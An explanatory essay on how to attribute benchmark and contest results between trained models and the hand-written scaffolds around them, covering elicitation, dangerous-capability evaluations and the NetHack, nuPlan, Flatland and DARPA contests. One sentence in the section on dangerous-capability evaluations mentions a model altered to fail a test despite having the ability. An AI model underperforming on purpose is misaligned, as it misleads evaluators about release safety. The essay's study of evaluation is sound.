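# Hand-engineered and learned systems in competition, and how to measure what an AI model contributes

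## Learned systems, hand-engineered systems and what a capability score measures

Researchers and governments have long used contests to compare computer programs that play games, drive vehicles or search software for security flaws. Some entries get most of their skill from training on data. Others follow rules and search procedures that programmers wrote by hand, and these have more than once matched or beaten the trained entries. AI agents raise the same comparison in a new form, because they run a trained language model inside hand-written software.

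A score in any of these settings belongs to the whole system that took the test, but readers tend to credit it to "AI" or to one named model. Constantin (2026) credits the result to a language model from OpenAI in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, as most reporters would. But a language model only produces text. Other software, which the headline doesn't mention, had to carry its commands to the test network and bring back the replies.

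The software around a model can change its benchmark score substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% inside one piece of surrounding software and 55.4% inside another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites these scores and observes that people read a single benchmark number in three incompatible ways. People comparing models read it as a fact about the model, those tracking the field read it as a fact about progress on the benchmark, and those choosing a product read it as a fact about the complete agent. The paper argues that only the last reading is well defined, because the other two need information that the published number leaves out.

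### Learned, hand-engineered and hybrid systems

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters, which are adjustable numbers fitted to data or experience. A large model has billions of them. For phone dictation, engineers ran a training procedure that adjusted the parameters until the program's output matched transcripts of recorded speech, so nobody had to write a rule for the sound of a word like "Tuesday".

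A hand-engineered system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from rules, search procedures and tools that people wrote. To write tax software, for example, a programmer reads the tax code and types in the brackets. A chess program that searches millions of positions using a procedure its programmer wrote is also hand-engineered, even though it may find a move the programmer would never have considered.

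A hybrid system combines learned and hand-written parts. Many navigation apps, for example, use a model fitted to past traffic to predict how long each stretch of road will take, then pass those predictions to a hand-written route-finding algorithm.

Most contest winners are hybrids. The best-known Go programs combine a neural network that judges positions with a hand-written search through possible moves, and self-driving vehicles combine learned perception with a lot of ordinary control code. The first two definitions therefore depend on the word "mainly", and a contest such as the NetHack Challenge, which put both kinds of program on one scoreboard, compares entries that differ in how much of each is learned.

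### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or retain anything from one call to the next. It becomes an agent when someone puts it inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a working loop. Many authors call this software a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and states that a test of "an agent" tests the scaffold and model together. It uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results.

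Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an image viewer crashes on a certain file. One turn of the loop goes like this.

| Step | What happens | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | The scaffold joins its standing instructions, the list of tools, the task and the record so far into one text | People wrote it |
| Choose an action | The model reads that text and produces a request, such as "run the viewer on this file under a debugger" | Learned |
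| Check the request | The scaffold parses the request, compares it with the permissions, and either passes it on or returns an error | People wrote it |
| Run the tool | The debugger runs the viewer and prints the line of code where it crashed | People wrote it, often years earlier and for human users |
| Return the result | The scaffold trims the output, adds it to the record, and starts another turn or stops | People wrote it |

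An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request. The record grows each time, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window). OpenAI therefore lists managing the context window among the responsibilities of its coding agent, Codex. The choice of what to drop from the record matters, and code in the scaffold usually determines when and how text is dropped.

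Zhang and colleagues write the loop as a formula, which shows exactly where the learned part enters. Let $s_t$ be everything on record at step $t$. The model does not see $s_t$. It sees $c(s_t)$, where $c$ is the scaffold's procedure for building the prompt. The model's action is then a draw from a probability distribution,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)),$$

with $\theta$ standing for the learned parameters. The tool returns an observation $o_t$, and the scaffold computes the next record $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$. The parameters $\theta$ appear in one place only. From this Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks are properties of the scaffold and not of the model.

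That conclusion goes beyond what the formula supports. A scaffold can show a model an error message, but whether the agent recovers still depends on what the model does with it. Counting rows in the table doesn't measure how much each part contributes either. Four of the five steps are hand-written, but nobody could have written the rules in advance for the remaining one, choosing the action. Each part's contribution varies and has to be measured. At one extreme, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold made all the decisions that mattered for execution and seven different models submitted byte-identical answers, so the scores could not show which model was better.

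The division of work between model and scaffold is also changing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six duties: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification. It also describes changes in both directions. Developers now train models to do planning, tool use and self-checking that the scaffold used to supply. Some scaffolds, in turn, are no longer purely hand-written, because their developers let an automatic search rewrite the prompts and control code. Most scaffolds can still fairly be described as written by people, but a growing number are exceptions.

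### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an especially important tool for agents in software security contests. It finds bugs by running a program on very many automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at the image viewer would start from a few valid pictures, flip or splice some of their bytes, and run the viewer on every result. Most modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and they keep any input that reaches somewhere new so they can vary it further. Someone must first write a fuzzing harness, the small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. An agent's scaffold is also called a harness, but the two are unrelated. Fuzzers were finding serious bugs long before language models existed, which makes it harder to assign credit in events like the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for cyber reasoning systems. These are fully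 automatic systems that find software vulnerabilities, prove them and patch them. If such a system runs a fuzzer and a language model side by side, a bug credited to the system could have come from either.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, further training or larger budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists typical techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another.

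The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it would score with better elicitation. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, and 45 once it has a debugger, the gap at the first measurement was at least 15 points. It may have been larger, since a better scaffold could raise the score further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It suggests using the amount of effort a motivated bad actor would put in as the standard, but doesn't specify how much that is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability applies only to one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that capability.

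The word "elicit" assumes that the ability is already in the model, and AISI describes the purpose of elicitation as unlocking "latent" abilities. This seems right for a prompt that tells a model to reason step by step, and much less clear for a calculator. A model that gets its sums right after someone connects a calculator has learned when to call it, but the calculator does the arithmetic. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the more neutral term "post-training enhancements" and offers a common unit for comparing them.

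The review measures an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and reaching that score without it would have taken an estimated amount $C'$ of training compute, the gain is $C'/C$. One example is Toolformer, a small language model whose developers trained it further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5.

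These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, say they are not highly confident in any single estimate, and studied models that are now several generations old. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also does not imply a gain of 20 in general. But a narrow gain is still enough to cause concern if it is in a dangerous capability.

### Why dangerous-capability evaluations need attribution

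A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else to do it. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs first. Many developers tie these decisions to thresholds fixed in advance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) addresses a similar possibility. Its stated aim is to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way into a company network that the network's builders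 did not plant.

Evaluators here want to measure the upper end of what a capable user could get out of the model. A low score from weak elicitation is worse than no score, because it falsely reassures people. In the Google DeepMind report's scenario, a developer releases a model widely, someone later discovers a new elicitation technique, and the safeguards turn out to have been too thin all along. Active elicitation also guards against a model that someone has altered to fail the test despite having the ability.

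When a system passes or fails a test, it matters whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. If the model made the gain, the next model will probably extend it, and forecasters can watch training runs and release dates. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model; Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at around $50 million. If the scaffold made the gain, anyone with the scaffold may get it from models already released. Far more people could do this than could train a leading model, and a developer would not stop them by holding back its next model.

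Models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, make this more pressing because nobody can recall the copies. In mid-2026, the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and says its setup probably underestimates them slightly. A better scaffold could therefore shorten the lag without further training. But it might not, because Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough, so a scaffold that greatly improves a leading model may do little for a weaker one. They recommend a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one that looks dangerous.

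### Three questions about a win

Much of the confusion about what a contest proves comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

The scoreboard shows which system won on those tasks, under those rules and with that budget of time and money. Of the three questions, this is the easiest to answer, but the answer is the least informative about the source of the ability.

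A ranking cannot show which part of a system caused it to win, because the entries usually differ in many ways at once. Finding the cause requires changing one part and keeping the rest the same. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) names three possible sources of a gain: a more capable model, a better scaffold, or a better match between the two. Statisticians call the match an interaction, meaning the part of a gain that appears only when a particular model and a particular scaffold are combined. Sometimes the cause lies outside the system. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed clearly better at querying a database. The model tended to limit the number of rows it requested, which happened to avoid a defect in the test setup. When an engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement vanished.

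Even a perfect division of credit for the last win doesn't show which part will drive the next gain. Suppose a scaffold adds ten points by making a model rerun the tests after every code change. If the next model does that unprompted, the same scaffold adds nothing, even though it caused the earlier win. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes this pattern: scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and those assumptions stop being true as models improve. Zhang and colleagues, however, point out that as Anthropic's models grew stronger, the company redesigned its own coding agent's scaffold rather than removing it. Both observations can be true, since old scaffolding may become useless while stronger models make new scaffolding worth building.

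## Contests that put both kinds of system on one scoreboard

Between 2020 and 2023, learned and hand-engineered programs competed under the same rules in three contests, set in a dungeon game, a driving simulator and a simplified railway. Hand-engineered entries won the dungeon game and the railway. A hybrid won the driving contest, but its hand-written part did all the driving. The margins were wide, but how much can be concluded from them about learning in general depends on what the entries contained and how the organisers scored them.

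### The NetHack Challenge, 2021

NetHack is a single-player computer game, first released in 1987, whose dungeon appears on screen as letters and symbols. Winning, which players call ascending, means getting through around 50 levels, retrieving an amulet and escaping with it. The game builds a new dungeon every time, and a player whose character dies starts again from nothing. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of moves.

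The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers wanted "symbolic" agents, their word for hand-engineered programs, to compete against "neural" agents, which use a neural network, the most common kind of learned system. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) lists four tracks: best overall agent, best neural agent, best symbolic agent, and best agent from an academic or independent team. An entry could compete in the neural track or the symbolic track but not both, and the overall track was open to everyone.

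Up to 15 entrants from each track went on to the final test, in which each submission played 4,096 games. Characters were assigned at random for every game, so a program had to play both strong ones, such as the Valkyrie, and weak ones, such as the Tourist. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. According to the NetHack Challenge web report, no program won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, so the median determined the ranking. The median rewards consistency, because a few very high scores with a strong character do little to raise it if the program does badly with the weak ones.

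Symbolic agents took the top three places overall. The next three went to the leaders of the neural track.

### How AutoAscend and RAPH work

AutoAscend, the overall winner, contains no neural network. One half of the program tracks the state of the game by reading the text on the screen and recording every level visited, the items there, the monsters seen and the contents of the character's bag. NetHack shows only one level at a time and hides much of it, so the record lets the program use facts from thousands of moves earlier.

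The other half chooses what to do. Its programmers wrote a set of strategies, each a routine for one purpose, such as exploring a level, fighting, or solving the boulder-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, who later trained networks on the program's recorded games, count eleven top-level strategies under one controller in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). A strategy usually takes many keystrokes, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt it. If a monster comes into view while the character is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight.

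In a fight, AutoAscend considers 34 actions. Moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in any of eight directions accounts for 32 of them. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that wards off some monsters. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the program takes the one with the highest score. The programmers took the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and the players' wiki. They also wrote rules for food. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none, it eats rations when hungry. As a last resort, it prays when fainting, but no more than once every 500 turns. The team reports that managing food this way improved results significantly, especially for characters who are poor fighters.

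RAPH won the neural track, but it is a hybrid. At each step, hand-written code answers any prompt on the screen, updates a map of the level and measures the distance to the nearest monster. If a monster is close, a neural network picks the next action. Otherwise the program goes down a list of hand-written skills, such as eating, exploring and managing items, and uses the first one that fits.

RAPH's team trained the network with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. During training they fast-forwarded through everything except encounters with monsters, so the network trained on one continuous series of battles. It chooses among 19 actions. Eight are moves or close-range attacks, eight are ranged attacks, and the other three call hand-written routines for waiting, praying and writing "Elbereth". The team also designed the network's inputs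 by hand.

The two programs are therefore more alike than their tracks suggest. Both follow hand-written rules for nearly everything outside combat, and AutoAscend's team singled out combat as the place where a trained model might improve their program. But the contest doesn't cleanly compare learned with hand-written fighting, because the rest of the code differs too. AutoAscend may have won for another reason, such as being better at finding food.

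Other neural entries relied more heavily on learning. Kakao Brain, second in the neural track, trained its networks from scratch, though the team restructured the set of actions by hand and trained separate networks for five of the game's thirteen roles. Piterbarg and colleagues regard the third-placed neural entry, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, as the best that was fully data-driven. (It has nothing to do with the OpenAI model of a similar name, which didn't exist yet.)

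### How large the lead was

Published figures for the symbolic systems' lead range from about three to about five times. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) reports the lead in mean as well as median scores. The other figures come from the organisers' paper and from Piterbarg and colleagues.

| What the figure compares | Symbolic lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, AutoAscend against RAPH | Nearly 3 times | Organisers' paper |
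| Median score, symbolic agents against "neural approaches" | Over 4 times | Piterbarg and colleagues |
| Mean score, AutoAscend against the winning neural entry | Close to 5 times | *Dungeons and Data* |
| Best single game from each track | 5 times | Organisers' paper |

Piterbarg and colleagues don't name the neural entry behind their figure. It is probably Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, because they build their own experiments on it and set aside RAPH and Kakao Brain for using hand-engineered parts. If so, the two median figures are compatible. AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of a hybrid and more than four times that of a program that learned everything from experience.

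The gap in means and best games is harder to interpret because RAPH seems to have ended some games on purpose. All 4,096 games had to finish within 24 hours, or about 21 seconds each if played one after another. Hambro and colleagues found signs that RAPH and the second-placed symbolic entry saved time by stopping games at a certain score. Stopping at a score above the median doesn't change the median, but it lowers the best scores and the mean. Some of the rise from three times to five times may therefore reflect early stopping rather than how well RAPH could play.

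Many entrants also "camped" in the early levels, killing monsters for points without trying to go deeper. RAPH and the third-placed neural entry show signs of having stayed on the first level. Camping protects a Tourist or a Healer from dangerous monsters and so raises the median, but it can't win the game. It probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character who doesn't explore runs out of food. The organisers concluded that a future contest would need a measure closer to actual progress.

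Even the winner, AutoAscend, was a long way from mastering NetHack. Its median score was about 5,300 points, and the players' wiki counts anything below 2,000 as a beginner's score. The organisers call the result "only just above" that level, which understates it a little. *Dungeons and Data* compares AutoAscend with some 48,000 people who played on a public server between 2009 and 2020, and its median score puts it within the top 7% of them. Many of those people tried the game a few times and gave up, but even among players who had got past the beginner level at least once, it is within the top 15%. It is still far from winning, since human games that end in ascension, NetHack's term for a win, average nearly 7 million points.

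### The nuPlan driving challenge, 2023

A self-driving system has to detect what is around it and then decide where to go. A program called a planner makes that decision. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, 25 teams submitted planners. The simulator supplied the map and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The 15-second scenarios came from 1,300 hours of recorded driving on real roads.

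nuPlan scores a planner in two ways. In open-loop scoring, the simulator replays the recording, and at each moment the planner predicts the car's path over the next eight seconds. The closer the prediction is to what the human driver did, the higher the score. The planner never controls the car, so a mistake has no consequences. In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives. The simulator moves the car according to the plan, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. It earns points for staying on the road, avoiding collisions that would be its fault, making progress, keeping to the speed limit and giving a comfortable ride.

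Closed-loop scoring has two versions. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the planner does. In the reactive version, they adjust their speed to the vehicle in front. The contest score was the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores, each out of 100.

The winning team published an analysis of why it won. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following traffic that dates from 2000. It sets the car's acceleration with one equation,

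$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,[1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2],$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safety margin. The engineer picks the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$ by hand. On an empty road a stationary car accelerates at $a$. The acceleration fades to zero as the car reaches its target speed, and if the gap ahead shrinks to $s^*$, a moving car brakes.

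The team built this rule into a larger rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which repeats six steps as it drives:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts the line down the middle of them.
2. It forecasts where every other road user will be over the next eight seconds by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It drafts 15 plans. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
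4. It simulates the first four seconds of each plan, using the same model of the car's motion as nuPlan itself.
5. It scores each simulated drive for obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable.
6. It picks the plan with the highest score, unless that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes hard.

None of these steps is learned. The team compared the planner with several others on its own benchmark of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The others included Urban Driver, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, which are learned planners from earlier papers. Members of the team had co-written the papers on the last two.

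| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 44 | 45 | 76 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 54 | 57 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Small network given a hand-written centreline | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-engineered | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-engineered | 92 | 93 | 44 |
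| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Closed scores 92 for driving in reactive traffic and 44 for matching the human's path. Urban Driver scores 44 and 76, so the ranking of the two reverses with the scoring method. The learned planners are good at predicting what a human would do next, which their developers trained them to do. But small errors build up once a planner is in control. In one of the paper's examples, the PDM-Open network begins to extrapolate its own mistakes after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

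A planner can get a high open-loop score with very little understanding of traffic. PDM-Open has the best score in the table apart from the recording itself, yet it receives no information about other vehicles, only the centreline and the car's own recent motion.

The 48-point gap between PDM-Closed and Urban Driver probably overstates the advantage of rules. The nuPlan organisers supplied a version of Urban Driver that scored 70 in non-reactive driving on the contest leaderboard, while the version in the table scored 45. Dauner and colleagues say differences in training data and settings probably explain this. PlanCNN is a fairer comparison, and PDM-Closed leads it by 20 points. Even the plain Intelligent Driver Model beats PlanCNN by a few points.

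PDM-Closed also had an advantage that came more from the contest's scoring than from better driving. Its scoring function in step 5 closely resembles nuPlan's own closed-loop scoring, so it could rate its 15 candidate plans by roughly the official criteria before choosing one. The learned planners were trained to copy human drivers instead. PDM-Closed's approach is legitimate, and a learned planner could in principle be trained on the same criteria, but the table doesn't include one that was. The table shows that rules written with the test's criteria in mind beat imitation of humans, which is a narrower finding than that rules beat learning.

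PDM-Closed scores just as well in the non-reactive simulator, where the other vehicles follow recordings, as in the reactive one, where the Intelligent Driver Model moves them. Favourable treatment by the reactive simulator therefore can't be the main explanation for the planner's result.

### What the learned part of the winning planner did

The team didn't enter PDM-Closed by itself. With scores of 92, 93 and 44 it would have averaged about 76, and the third-placed team scored 85. Instead they added a network that corrects the later part of the planned path to make it look more like a human's. For a point on the path $t$ seconds ahead,

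$$w^{t}_{\text{hybrid}} = w^{t}_{\text{closed}} + \mathbb{1}[t > C]\,\phi^{t},$$

where $w^{t}_{\text{closed}}$ is the position that PDM-Closed chose, $\phi^{t}$ is the network's correction, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t > C]$ switches the correction on only after $C = 2$ seconds. nuPlan's controller steers by the first two seconds of the plan and ignores the rest. The network could therefore raise the open-loop score without ever touching the car.

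The open-loop score rose from 44 to 84, and the closed-loop scores did not change. When the team let the network correct the whole path, including the first two seconds, the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

A preliminary version of this hybrid, with GC-PGP as its learned part, won the contest with an average of 90, ahead of 87 for the runner-up. The learned part contributed nothing to the driving but was probably decisive for the win, so which component deserves the credit depends on whether one uses the closed-loop score or the contest score.

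The closed-loop results also have limits. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, partly because a car caught between two lanes often collides in the simulator and loses many points. It also depends on detailed maps and near-perfect information about other road users, which a real car may not have. Apart from the contest's hidden test set, the team didn't test it in unfamiliar towns or new kinds of situation.

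### The Flatland train-scheduling challenge, 2020

Flatland was also a NeurIPS contest. Swiss Federal Railways, which handles more than 10,000 train runs a day, helped build its simulator because one breakdown can disrupt the whole network. Trains in the simulator move along a grid of track cells, one cell per time step, and break down at random for 20 to 50 steps. They can't reverse, so two trains that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the simulation.

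In *Flatland Competition 2020*, Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021) report that teams labelled their entries as reinforcement learning, operations research or other. Operations research is the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and routing, and the entries under that label used hand-written search procedures. Every entry faced the same hidden series of railways, which grew larger and busier as the test went on. An entry could use up to four processor cores and had eight hours to get through as many railways as possible. For each railway, it had ten minutes for initial planning and ten seconds for each time step after that.

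The score for one railway with $n$ trains and a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps was, apart from a small bonus when every train arrived,

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i}{n\,t_{\max}},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of steps before train $i$ arrived, or $t_{\max}$ if it never did. A railway on which no train arrives scores 0, and faster arrivals bring the score closer to 1. The total was the sum over all railways.

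The winning entry, which used operations research, scored 297.5, 39% more than the best reinforcement-learning entry's 214.2. Speed explains little of this gap, since the winner got through 363 railways and the learned entry 336. The larger difference was in the share of trains that arrived, which was 98.6% for the winner and 78.5% for the learned entry.

The winner's basic method puts the trains in order of priority and plans a path for each in turn, avoiding the paths already fixed. When a train breaks down, the method holds others back so that trains still pass each point in the planned order. The team reports that this basic version scored 282.6, 68 points above the best learned entry. Refinements added another 15 points. They included a faster path search, repeated attempts to replan small groups of trains, and a scheme that delays planning some trains until others are moving.

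Laurent and colleagues attribute the lead to central planning. A search procedure can plan complicated manoeuvres among many trains at once, while the learned entries had each train choose its own actions from a limited view of the track ahead. Every team had access to the full state of the simulator, but the changing number of trains and size of the grid made it hard to turn that state into something a network could learn from. The best learned entry let trains exchange messages, which its team found the most useful of its additions. That team had trained on fairly small railways, though, and warned that performance might drop on larger ones.

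The mix of railways also mattered. All four entries the organisers analysed scored very highly on small railways with few trains, apart from some lapses by the weakest. Scores began to fall around the tenth level of difficulty, where the number of trains started to grow faster. A contest that stopped at the ninth level would have shown hardly any gap between the top entries.

As in NetHack, the learned entries contained a lot of hand-written code. The leading reinforcement-learning teams all chose by hand which track features their networks would see, skipped the cells where a train has no real choice, and limited how many trains could be on the grid at once. The fourth-placed of these teams added a traffic-light rule that let only one train at a time into a busy group of junctions, and called it the most effective part of its system. The score of 214.2 therefore also came from a hybrid system,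 and may overstate what learning would have achieved without such help.

### What the rules held equal and what they left open

A shared scoreboard prevents some common causes of misleading comparisons, because teams can't choose test cases that suit them or grade their own work. AIcrowd, the company that hosted the NetHack Challenge, ran the game separately from the entrants' code so that no program could tamper with its score. It also gave each entry the same hardware, with four processor cores and one graphics chip, and the same time limits.

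Those limits apply only to the test itself, and a learned system does most of its computing earlier, in training. The Flatland winner ran four copies of its search in parallel during the test, one for each core, and adjusted the amount of searching to fit the eight hours. A tighter time limit would have hurt the search more than the networks, and a looser one might have widened the search's lead.

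Entrants could prepare for the test almost however they liked. The contest's official page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, allowed any outside information, any training method and any amount of computing. Kakao Brain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, using 224 processor cores and 16 graphics chips in total. The Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 team published a starter version that anyone could train in under a day on one graphics chip. The scoreboard labels both kinds of effort only as "neural".

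Expert knowledge was just as free, but it was far easier to build into hand-engineered systems. A programmer can read on the wiki that a certain monster is dangerous to touch and write a rule to avoid it. Hambro and colleagues note that nobody had a good way to give the same page to a reinforcement-learning agent. This was a real advantage of hand-written rules in 2021, but a change in learning methods could remove it, since language models, for instance, can read a wiki.

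The learned entries were also less varied than the label suggests. The organisers provided starter code for the neural track, while teams in the symbolic track wrote everything from scratch, often many thousands of lines. The starter code made it easier to enter a neural agent, but it also meant that the vast majority of neural entries grew out of two starter programs and used the same family of reinforcement-learning methods. The result is therefore strong evidence about that family in 2021, but much weaker evidence about methods that nobody entered.

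Labour is the hardest factor to judge, because the scoreboards did not record hours worked and the teams chose which kind of system to build. The NetHack Challenge organisers were surprised to learn that the best symbolic teams often had extensive machine-learning experience. Both winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track, but switched when they found that their symbolic methods scaled much better. This is probably the contest's best evidence for hand-written rules, since these teams could have built either kind of system and had tried to build a neural one. But the neural track also lost two of the competition's strongest teams, which may explain some of AutoAscend's threefold lead.

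## Builders' own accounts of the DARPA vehicle races and the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and a contest for automatic hacking systems in 2016. After the races, the leading vehicle teams published long papers on how their machines worked and why they thought they had done well. The papers include details missing from the race results, such as how much testing a team did and what went wrong on the day. But they are case reports written by the people who built the systems, and nobody reran a race with one part of the system removed.

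Of the vehicle races, only the 2007 one can fairly be described as a victory of careful engineering over machine learning, though people often remember the races that way. The description fits the 2005 winner poorly, and nobody won in 2004.

| Race | Course | Best result | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon), 7.4 miles | 0 of 15 |
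| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of the Mojave Desert | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 53 min 58 s | 5 of 23 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 53 miles of roads at a former air base, with traffic | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), 4 h 10 min 20 s | 6 of 11, three of them without human help |

The 2005 distance comes from Orenstein (2005), in *Computerized Car Is Champ*, and the other figures come from the teams' papers.

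In the desert races, each vehicle had to drive itself the whole way and finish within ten hours. Two or three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of map points that marked a corridor, with a speed limit for each stretch. The vehicles therefore had to find the road within the corridor and avoid obstacles, but did not have to work out a route across the desert.

### Sandstorm and the prepared route, 2004

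Carnegie Mellon's team tried to do as much of the work as possible before the start. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes a map of about 50,000 square miles around the likely course. The team spent roughly 1,000 hours correcting the map's road data by hand, but accepted that they could never correct all of it and decided to perfect the route instead. When DARPA released the route file, an automatic planner drafted a path, and 14 people at workstations divided it up and improved it using aerial images. The team's vehicle, Sandstorm, then followed that path, using its lasers to make small adjustments.

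Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's entry in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, went farther than any other vehicle, averaging over 15 mph for 25 minutes, but hit three fence posts and a boulder before getting stuck on a hairpin bend. Its sensors detected all three posts, but its path-adjustment software was designed for trails with raised or rough edges and responded too weakly to isolated posts to steer around them. The team knew about this weakness before the race.

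The prepared route contributed to the last two incidents. Near the boulder, it ran about a metre left of the middle of the road, and the software allowed Sandstorm a corridor only a metre wide at its narrowest. The lasers detected the boulder, but avoiding it would have meant leaving that corridor. At the hairpin, a sharp angle in the route triggered a filter that discarded the laser data. Sandstorm continued using only satellite positioning, cut the corner, put a wheel over the edge and ran up against a rock.

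Urmson and colleagues blame some of this on the short schedule, which left too little time to test the software. They also conclude that a vehicle needs to build a map as it drives, because Sandstorm judged the ground one laser scan at a time. The system that performed best in 2004 relied on human preparation and hand-written control, but it covered only about 5% of the course.

### What Stanley learned and what people wrote, 2005

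Stanley was a Volkswagen with five lasers and a camera on its roof. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) credit much of the car's success to "the pervasive use of machine learning" and extensive testing, but the software they describe is a hybrid of hand-engineered and learned parts, with learning in three places.

The laser map marked the ground ahead as clear, blocked or unknown. Its basic test reported an obstacle wherever two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold. With the threshold set at 15 cm, the test labelled 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as blocked. An error of less than half a degree in the vehicle's estimated tilt was enough to make flat road register as an obstacle.

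The team noticed that the false heights grew with the time between the two measurements. They therefore replaced the simple test with a probabilistic one,

$$p(|Z_i - Z_j| > \delta) > \alpha,$$

where $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the measured heights and $\alpha$ is a confidence threshold, for example 0.05. The variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the time between the measurements, so two points measured far apart in time need a larger difference to count as an obstacle.

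People designed this test, but a learning procedure set its parameters. A person drove the vehicle only over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as blocked. It then changed $\delta$, $\alpha$ and the noise settings one at a time, keeping each change that made the map agree better with the labels. On separate test data, false obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. This drop can't be credited to learning alone, because the hand-built error model and the fitted settings were introduced together. The paper gives no figure for the new test with hand-chosen settings.

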